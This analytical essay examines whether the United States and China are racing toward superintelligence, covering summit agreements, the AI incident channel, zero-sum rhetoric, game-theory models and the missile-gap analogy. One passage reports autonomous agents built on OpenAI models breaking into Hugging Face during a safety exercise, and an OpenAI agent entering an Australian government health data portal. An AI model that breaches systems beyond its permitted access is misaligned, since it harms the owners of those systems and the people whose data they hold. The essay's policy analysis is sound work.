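Whether the two countries are racing is fairly easy to check, but the rest of the test concerns situations that have not happened, so the evidence for it is indirect. Only a preference for a cooperative outcome rules out deadlock, and the two countries might want joint safety work but not restraint.

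### Are both sides racing?

The American government says it is in a race. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, with more than 90 measures to remove rules that slow AI companies down, speed up the construction of data centres and sell American AI to allies. The plan also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy combines government data and supercomputers with AI to speed up scientific research. The mission is more about using AI than about building superintelligence.

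Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls help the United States stay ahead only by slowing its rival. In November 2026, the best chip that Chinese firms could buy with a licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

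The United States tightened these controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. The new rules restrict that remote access.

A day earlier, the State Department had announced a declaration by the United States and nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings.

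China's best-known AI programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI. China's cabinet announced it in August 2025, and it aims for new AI devices and agents to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government is also trying to make China self-sufficient in chips, and in 2024 it set up a national investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for this purpose.

These two aims do not always fit with a race to build the most powerful AI. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, where he thought they were "probably many years behind". A country racing as fast as it could would presumably buy every chip it could get. The low orders suggest that China will accept slower progress now to avoid depending on the United States later, though Bessent is not a neutral source. The companies that rented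 chips abroad seem to have been less willing to wait.

Neither government has offered to slow AI development. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as VOA reported. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. They differ on regulation, but a government could do everything Xi asked for without slowing down.

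The United States says it is racing towards the most advanced AI. In China, the evidence of such a race is clearer for some companies than for the government.

### Would either lose by stopping alone?

Both governments act as if falling behind would harm them. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That reason would hold even if nobody could ever build superintelligence.

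Part of China's reason is that it does not trust the United States with a lead. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using its rules on computing power and chips to suppress Chinese AI. The ministry also complained that the US Treasury had no factual basis for the sanctions it imposed on a Chinese AI start-up over alleged theft of trade secrets. A government that believes this will expect a stronger United States to put more pressure on it.

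Officials choose arguments to defend their policies, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they believe. The chip controls are better evidence because they cost American companies sales and created friction just before a summit.

How much ground a country loses by stopping also depends on how long it stops. If the United States were eight months ahead, it could pause for three months and still be five months ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead pauses whatever the laggard does. American officials claim a large lead but conclude that they must protect it, perhaps partly because they doubt it is large enough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

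China might lose less than the United States by stopping alone for a short time. It would give up a chance of overtaking the leader, but it could still copy published methods and train its own models on the outputs of American ones. It would lose much more from a long stop, because it would remain dependent on a rival that has already restricted what it can buy. So this part of the test probably holds for both countries if the stop lasts years, but it is doubtful for a pause of a few months.

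### What the two governments have agreed

The diplomatic record is the best evidence on whether the two governments want to cooperate.

| Date | Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials, Geneva | First talks between the governments on AI risks; no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
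| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Mainly trade; a Board of Trade followed |
| September 2026 | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, New York | An AI dialogue during trade talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A continuing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military AI decisions, according to Bessent; nothing in writing |

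In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides held no more talks of this kind while Biden was president, although each backed the other's AI resolution at the United Nations in 2024.

More senior officials took over in 2026. He and Bessent led the September dialogue, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports. They held it under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks, and a Chinese spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) said follow-up work would stay under that mechanism. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips may now interrupt safety talks more easily.

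#### The incident channel

A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and on a further exchange about the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments described the agreement in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They did not explain in detail what the channel was for. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

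Recent accidents show why a channel might be useful. During a safety exercise, hundreds of autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. China could easily mistake a similar accident in its power grid for a deliberate attack, which is the error Xiao warns about.

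Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel between the two countries to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings.

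China's negotiators seem to have had similar questions in mind. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side about their plans for November. In its account, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides had run short of time in September and left the details for later. They needed to define a "major risk" and decide what kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They also had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to do so.

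VOA, citing Reuters, reported that by mid-November the channel was still not operational and the governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials.

#### Exchanging testing practices

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of keeping human judgement in command and setting up the incident channel, but did not say whether the channel was ready, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out.

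This plan is the closest thing on record to joint safety work, at least if engineers compare their methods in detail. But Bessent's words about an exchange of practices could also mean that officials swap documents that are already public.

#### Human control of military AI

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

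As Bessent describes it, the understanding is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since a human would be involved whether a commander approved a whole operation once or had to approve every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

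The promise is easy to keep in peacetime, since few governments want a machine to start a war. It would be harder to keep during a war, when the side that decides faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions. He also said that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless both sides define which decisions people must make.

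#### "Joint guardrails"

Trump said on 19 November that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

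### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed an AI meeting for 27 November. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, described the meeting on 24 November as due that month. There seems to be no public report that it happened. The Associated Press account of relations on 1 December, carried by WPXI, covers the Shenzhen summit and the quarrel over chips but does not mention an AI meeting.

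The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. They may also count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since observers had expected the talks to take place around or during it. Missing the date would be a bad sign, because a meeting is among the easiest things the two sides could have agreed to, but it would not show that either had lost interest. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

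Even a successful exchange would have been a discussion, not joint research. Everything the two governments have agreed on so far is coordination under Bucknall and colleagues' definitions. That coordination might make collaboration easier later, but no American and Chinese government scientists are known to be testing a model together.

### Scientists and safety institutes

American and Chinese scientists already work together. In Bucknall and colleagues' data, American safety researchers' foreign co-authors are most often based in China. But figures for AI research as a whole show that this cooperation may be levelling off. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

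Joint papers, unlike summit statements, are joint research, and they are good evidence that American and Chinese scientists find each other useful. But the papers are usually written by academics about methods and models that are open to everyone, so they do little to show that either government would let its experts discuss an unreleased model.

China is outside the main network of government safety institutes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States, eight other countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024. In February 2025 Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, so it is not obvious which of them would carry out a joint test with a foreign government.

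In June 2025 the American government also changed its institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and telling it to assess the capabilities and security risks of foreign AI. The institute later tested publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported security weaknesses. American government scientists are therefore studying the safety of Chinese models, but they are studying them as a rival's products and without Chinese colleagues.

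Unofficial dialogues bring together scientists who would not otherwise meet. Since October 2023, senior researchers from China and Western countries have met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval.

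These meetings mostly produce statements rather than experiments, but they show that leading scientists on both sides take loss of control seriously. That makes it harder for either government to dismiss the idea as the other's propaganda. Xi's remarks about human control resemble what the scientists have been saying, but he could have made them for other reasons, such as wanting to keep AI under the Communist Party's control.

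### China may be after something else

Perhaps there is no race to superintelligence because only American companies are trying to build it, while China is putting ordinary AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. The AI Plus targets support this view because they measure how many people use AI, not how capable it is. The low orders for H200 chips are also consistent with it.

If this is right, the United States could slow down without letting China reach superintelligence first. It would be racing because it had misjudged its rival, like the American scientists who worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build it first.

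But a country can pursue adoption and advanced AI at the same time. Sales from ordinary uses can help pay for a company's next model, and data from those uses can improve it. Some Chinese companies also say they want much more than useful software. In September 2025, for instance, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named superintelligence as its goal. The Chinese government could also adopt that goal later, when China has better chips. The evidence that the two governments have different priorities is stronger than the evidence that there is no race.

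### Leaders may not fear loss of control

A government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely has little reason to pause, whatever its scientists say. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". The next day he said superintelligence might be "too super". The first remark suggests he sees a small risk and the second a larger one, but both are too vague to show which side of the switch point in the earlier models he is on.

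Both governments clearly believe smaller AI accidents can happen, or they would not have agreed on an incident channel. But a leader could want a warning about an AI agent that breaks into a website and still regard a system that nobody can ever correct as science fiction.

Some people who build AI do fear it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reported. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. New American leaders could therefore change the US payoffs even if nothing changed in China.

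### Both may prefer to race

Oye's advice to suspect deadlock first applies here. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Someone who meant this literally would accept a pause only if it locked in an American lead, and China would have little reason to accept such a pause.

Experts also expect little cooperation. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. These forecasts are consistent with deadlock, but also with a stag hunt between governments that do not trust each other.

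The two countries do not seem to be in deadlock over warnings and shared tests. They went ahead with the Shenzhen talks despite the new chip rules, and the Chinese government has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He was probably right that both sides can want such safeguards while racing. That makes the safeguards easier to agree on, but it also makes agreement on them weak evidence that either side would slow down.

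### Companies may set the pace

Even if Chinese laboratories closed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another, so a pact between the two governments might not remove the main cause of the race.

Companies and governments sometimes want different things. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to sell chips to China, while some American officials wanted to block the sales. KJZZ reports that Trump's cabinet was also divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring sales and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent taking a harder line. China's government has urged firms to use Chinese chips, but companies in a hurry rented American ones abroad.

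Governments still have power over their companies. Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, so he evidently believes he can give them orders. Chinese leaders have even more power over their companies. A government that lets its firms race has decided not to stop them, perhaps because it likes the result. Competition between companies explains much of the speed, but not why neither state has slowed them down.

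### Evidence that would tell these explanations apart

More meetings would help only a little in telling these explanations apart, because states would hold them under nearly all of them. Suppose someone thinks the two countries are equally likely to be in a stag hunt or a deadlock over slowing down. States might agree on an incident channel 80% of the time in a stag hunt and 60% of the time in a deadlock, since a warning is useful even to a state that is racing. News of the agreement would then raise that person's estimate of the chance of a stag hunt only from 50% to 57%.

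Suppose instead that each state let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres, and that this would happen in 30% of stag hunts but only 3% of deadlocks. Seeing it happen would raise the chance of a stag hunt from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a step that requires a large sacrifice is much better evidence than one that requires little or none.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
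|---|---|---|
| China wants adoption | Beijing gives scarce chips to hospitals and factories first | Beijing reserves them for a few enormous training runs |
| Leaders do not fear loss of control | They ignore a serious accident in their own laboratories | They order one of their own companies to hold back a powerful model |
| Both prefer to race | A government rejects a pause even with inspections it trusts | It offers to accept inspections if its rival does |
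| Companies set the pace | American firms keep the same speed when Chinese firms fall behind | Firms ask to slow down and their government refuses |

More than one explanation could be true at once. For example, the American government might prefer to race while the Chinese government cares mainly about adoption. A refusal to pause would also be ambiguous if the offer lacked inspections, because even a government in a stag hunt would refuse if it expected the other side to cheat.

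The incident channel could provide some evidence soon, if the governments do what Triolo says it requires. A law that made companies report their worst accidents and let officials share some of those reports with a rival would annoy the companies and reveal embarrassing failures. Passing it anyway would be better evidence of a real interest in shared safety than another summit, though it would not prove that either government wanted to slow down.

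## How does zero-sum language strengthen the equilibrium?

Zero-sum language describes any gain for one country as a loss for the other. In theory, leaders who believe it see fewer deals worth making and more reason to race. But there is little direct evidence that talk of a race has changed what either government does, and the two countries would have reasons to compete even without such talk.

### Why AI development is not zero-sum

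In a *zero-sum* game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one player can gain only what the other loses. The players have nothing to negotiate, because no outcome is better for both than another. A prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. If mutual restraint gives each country a payoff of 2 and mutual arming gives each 1, both countries are worse off when both arm, and their total payoff falls from 4 to 2.

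Parts of the AI competition are zero-sum, since only one country can be first. But both countries lose if the winner's system escapes control, and both could gain from advanced AI if neither used it to dominate the other. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect those gains to include faster growth, scientific progress and cures for diseases.

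Zero-sum language describes the AI race only in terms of winning and losing, which hides the option of calling it off. Goldstein and Salib compare the race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with half a mile to go might take that bet against an opponent who has just started, but two runners who start level would both do better to cancel. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States and China should race less as the gap between them closes. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut more corners when they learn that they are close, but those teams have no way to cancel the race.

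Babic and Wong argue that in a race, two sides compete for something that only one can have and that neither can keep the other away from. AI models are nearly the reverse. Many people can use one model at once, and OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, although anyone can run the models that DeepSeek releases under open licences. This argument is good for commerce but weaker for military power, which is worth less to a country whose rival has more of it. Their own example of a race, from the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, is not zero-sum. Two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses, but both die if neither swerves.

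### Relative gains

A state may care about how far ahead it is as well as about how well off it is. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this in a formula for how secure a state feels:

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ

Here *m*ᵢ is the state's own AI capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and *ψ* measures rivalry. A state with *ψ* = 0 ignores its rival's progress, while one with *ψ* = 1 cares only about the gap between the two capabilities.

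Suppose a research deal would raise both states' capabilities by 10. Each state values the deal at 10 − 10*ψ*.

| Rivalry (*ψ*) | Value of the deal to each state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −2 |

The deal is the same in every row. At *ψ* = 1 the game is zero-sum, and above 1 each state would give something up to block a deal that would make it stronger.

Most real deals fail at a lower *ψ* than this, because they help one side more than the other. If one state gains 10 and the other gains 8, the second values the deal at 8 − 10*ψ* and refuses once *ψ* is above 0.8. Both states accept only if the smaller gain is more than *ψ* times the larger. At *ψ* = 0.9 the two gains have to be almost equal, and nobody can measure the benefits of shared research that precisely.

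Catalini and colleagues use the formula to argue that rival states will cut alignment work to a minimum if it slows them down. They say a state that pauses alone loses because *ψ* is above zero, but it would lose its own progress even if *ψ* were zero, so the loss does not depend on rivalry.

Rivalry makes a mutual pause more attractive. Suppose that when both states race for a year, each gains 10 in capability, and that any racing creates a shared danger that lowers each state's payoff by 4. With *ψ* at 0, racing together is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to each, so both prefer it to stopping. With *ψ* at 0.8, each state also counts 80% of the other's gain as its own loss, so racing together is worth 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, and both would rather stop. Each would still gain by cheating, so the deadlock has become a prisoner's dilemma. Rivalry is therefore a bigger obstacle to deals that make both sides stronger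 than to deals that hold both back.

Safety research that lowers a shared danger without adding to anyone's capability is also still worthwhile when *ψ* is high. If it saves each state an expected loss of 3, it is worth 3 to each, unless they apply *ψ* to the rival's survival too. A state that did so with *ψ* = 1 would not mind a disaster that hurt both countries equally. Few leaders can be that indifferent, although the indifference follows from the slogan that beating the other side is all that matters.

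### Four ways in which words can change a decision

Talk of a race can also change a decision without making anyone more hostile. In the simple model of racing and pausing, a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will. If winning is worth 1, loss of control is worth −9 and the risk is 20%, the state must be at least 44% sure that its rival will pause. Suppose a government is 60% sure, so it pauses. Each later row of the table changes one of that government's beliefs or incentives.

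| Effect of race talk | Change | Confidence needed | Confidence it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% | 60% |
| Winning and losing both seem to matter more | From 1 to 2 | 89% | 60% |
| The rival seems less likely to hold back | From 60% to 30% | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of control seems less likely | From 20% to 12% | 81% | 60% |
| A pause costs the leader support at home | From 0 to 0.5 | 72% | 60% |

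Any one of these changes is enough to make the government race. I invented their sizes, but three smaller changes can have the same effect together, even if none would alone. For example, if winning and losing matter 1.2 instead of 1, the risk seems to be 18%, and a pause has a political penalty of 0.1, the government needs to be 67% sure.

#### A larger prize

The American AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. In 2017, President Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) described this view as commonplace in the world's capitals. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, belief in a decisive prize drives export controls and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such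 a belief also makes a pause harder to sustain.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the prize for winning the AI race is much smaller than politicians claim, because the race has no finish line and knowledge spreads to rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rival too. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. AI that rapidly improved itself might also produce a lasting lead, though they doubt it.

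#### A rival that will not stop

Advocates of racing often say that China would race whatever America did, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out. If so, there is no point in offering a pause. Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Some claims about the rival have been hard to support with evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

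Such claims can become self-fulfilling. If America speeds up because it expects China to race, Chinese officials see a reason to speed up too, which confirms what American officials expected. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*: each state takes steps to protect itself, the other sees them as threats, and both end up less safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that a mere rumour that a rival is months from AGI could cause a crisis. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns more specifically that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where those companies get their most advanced chips.

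A careful listener would not take talk of a race too seriously, because politicians have domestic reasons for it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington would honour a pause. It expects to hear race talk 80% of the time from a government that would honour the pause and 95% from one that would not. Hearing such talk should lower its estimate only to 56%.

#### Less attention to loss of control

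The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. Someone who accepts that ranking will worry less about an AI system that nobody controls. Officials in the Biden administration seem to have ranked the risks similarly. In January 2025, according to an Axios account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but every private conversation came back to China.

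Being in a race can also lead people to accept a danger they still see. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not deny that alignment might be imperfect. In the model, his statement is a judgement about the prize rather than about the chance of losing control.

The same person can hold both fears. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026 he was publicly doubting that people could control a superintelligence.

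#### A deal that looks like surrender

Xiao argues that talk of an AI race makes it politically hard to propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event in Congress and called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports.

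Zero-sum language from the US can also make it harder to argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

Zero-sum language does not always prevent a deal. Around the time of the Sanders event, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A few months later, he led the American side in the AI dialogue with China. An official with a reputation for toughness may even find negotiating easier, because political opponents cannot easily call him soft.

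### Is the race a fiction?

Academics began criticizing talk of an AI race soon after it started. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They warned that people might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict might become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They did not claim that the race was entirely invented. Companies were competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

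Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of a race for decisive advantage distorts reality and could become true because people believe it. According to a similar argument quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story. On this view, many who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser rules, and the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

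There is some evidence for this view beyond China's focus on adoption. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI Plus plan. Nor did it find a concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power, as a state-led AGI project would probably require. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Transformer's article is not independent support, because its author is writing a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. And China's latest five-year plan does include exploring ways to develop general AI.

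"Fiction" is therefore too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole, but it fits the narrower claim that Beijing is already committed to racing to build superintelligence. A government could compete hard with China over chips and exports and still be wrong to think that a pause would let China dominate the world.

### How Chinese officials and scholars talk about it

Chinese leaders also use competitive language. According to *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025), Xi called on the country in April 2025 to "achieve self-reliance and strength" and "secure a competitive edge in AI", though he did not name the United States. American officials can read those words as a declaration that China is racing, just as Chinese officials can read the Action Plan as a declaration that the United States is.

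In international settings, Chinese officials more often speak of cooperation and respect for different ethical traditions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox* attributes this partly to conviction and partly to diplomatic strategy. A country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader that there is no race, so Americans have some reason to discount what Chinese officials say about it, though the officials may still be right.

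Chinese scholars have made the argument in more detail. Xiao says that describing AI development as a race leaves out how much AI depends on supply chains, talent and open-source software that cross borders, and leads officials to see even a precaution as a strategic move. She asks the two countries to manage shared risks separately from their competition over capabilities, which she does not ask them to end. In the formula's terms, they could keep a high *ψ* for military power without applying it to accidents. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out" more useful policy.

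### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies then predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

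The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number of operational launchers was probably about four.

The race continued after the correction. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to station missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones, and the Soviet Union later built a very large force of its own. By then each side could justify its buildup by citing the other's real weapons instead of the original mistake.

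It is hard to say how much of this came from the language. Khrushchev's bluff and poor intelligence also misled Americans, and the two countries would have been enemies even without a slogan. The case does show that a false belief about a rival can feed an arms race, and that the rival may help create that belief. A similar false belief about AI would be harder to correct, because satellites can count missile launchers but cannot show whether a government is willing to pause AI development.

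### What experiments, surveys and word counts show

The clearest experimental evidence that wording affects cooperation comes from a study by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. They had Stanford undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, with the same payoffs. Roughly two-thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", but only about one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

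Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found that this kind of effect disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's choice. This suggests a game's name mainly changes what players expect of each other, not what they want. If states behave similarly, race talk does most of its harm by lowering trust, and it would do less harm if each government could see what the other was doing. But a label probably affects governments less than it affects students playing for small stakes, because governments have decades of experience of each other and the students know almost nothing about their partners.

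None of this research tests how talk of an AI race affects the officials who make AI policy, and there seems to be no good experiment that does.

Opinion surveys give indirect evidence of how race talk affects the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. Years of race talk have therefore not turned the American or Chinese public against rules for AI. The survey does not show how many of them would accept a pause, or what they would have thought without the race talk.

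Counting mentions of China can make an official text look much less competitive than it is. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The finished plan is titled *Winning the Race* but contains only three substantive references to China, by the Australian Institute of International Affairs' count. These counts also don't measure whether the language changed anyone's mind.

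Spending figures have the same weakness. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned about China. But AI also improved greatly in those years, which would have been a good reason to spend more on it even without the warnings.

### The words may matter less than the rivalry

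Perhaps politicians talk about a race because they are in one. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues, much as Tan does, that each side would launch an unsafe system to stop the other from getting there first. If so, less hostile language would change very little, because the rival's power would still be a threat and each government would still need a way to check what the other was doing.

The same language can also support different policies. President Biden restricted chip sales to China to keep America ahead. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American technology. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. Both administrations talked about winning a race, so that language alone cannot explain their different policies.

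Companies may use zero-sum language mostly to get things they already wanted. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, finds that industry and security officials use the race to argue against competition and privacy rules and for more state support. They do not always succeed. In 2025 lobbyists said a ten-year ban on state AI laws was important for beating China, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 to 1. An earlier campaign, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed that bill, but he mainly objected that it covered only the largest models.

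These cases involve domestic rules, which voters and state governments can defend. A pact with China would have fewer defenders, so talk of an AI race may do it more damage.

Fear of a rival can also lead governments and companies to do useful things. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that the space race drove rapid innovation and helped bring about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In AI, a company that expects Chinese spies has a stronger reason to protect its models, and that protection also makes them harder for terrorists to steal. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for strict chip controls and thorough testing of models for national security risks. An official who would ignore a warning about loss of control of AI might fund those tests out of fear of China.

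This argument works best for dangers that look like enemy attacks, such as theft, cyberattacks and biological weapons. It works less well for loss of control, because a government that funds work on that problem in order to win will be tempted to stop as soon as the work slows it down.

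## Why do rivals not pool safety research even where both would gain?

Rivals often keep safety research to themselves because sharing it can also reveal other things, such as military secrets or ways to build more powerful AI. Withholding research is sensible when that loss outweighs the added safety. But governments and companies also withhold research that would make both countries safer. Sometimes the law restricts sharing or a company profits from secrecy, and sometimes each side expects the other to take without giving.

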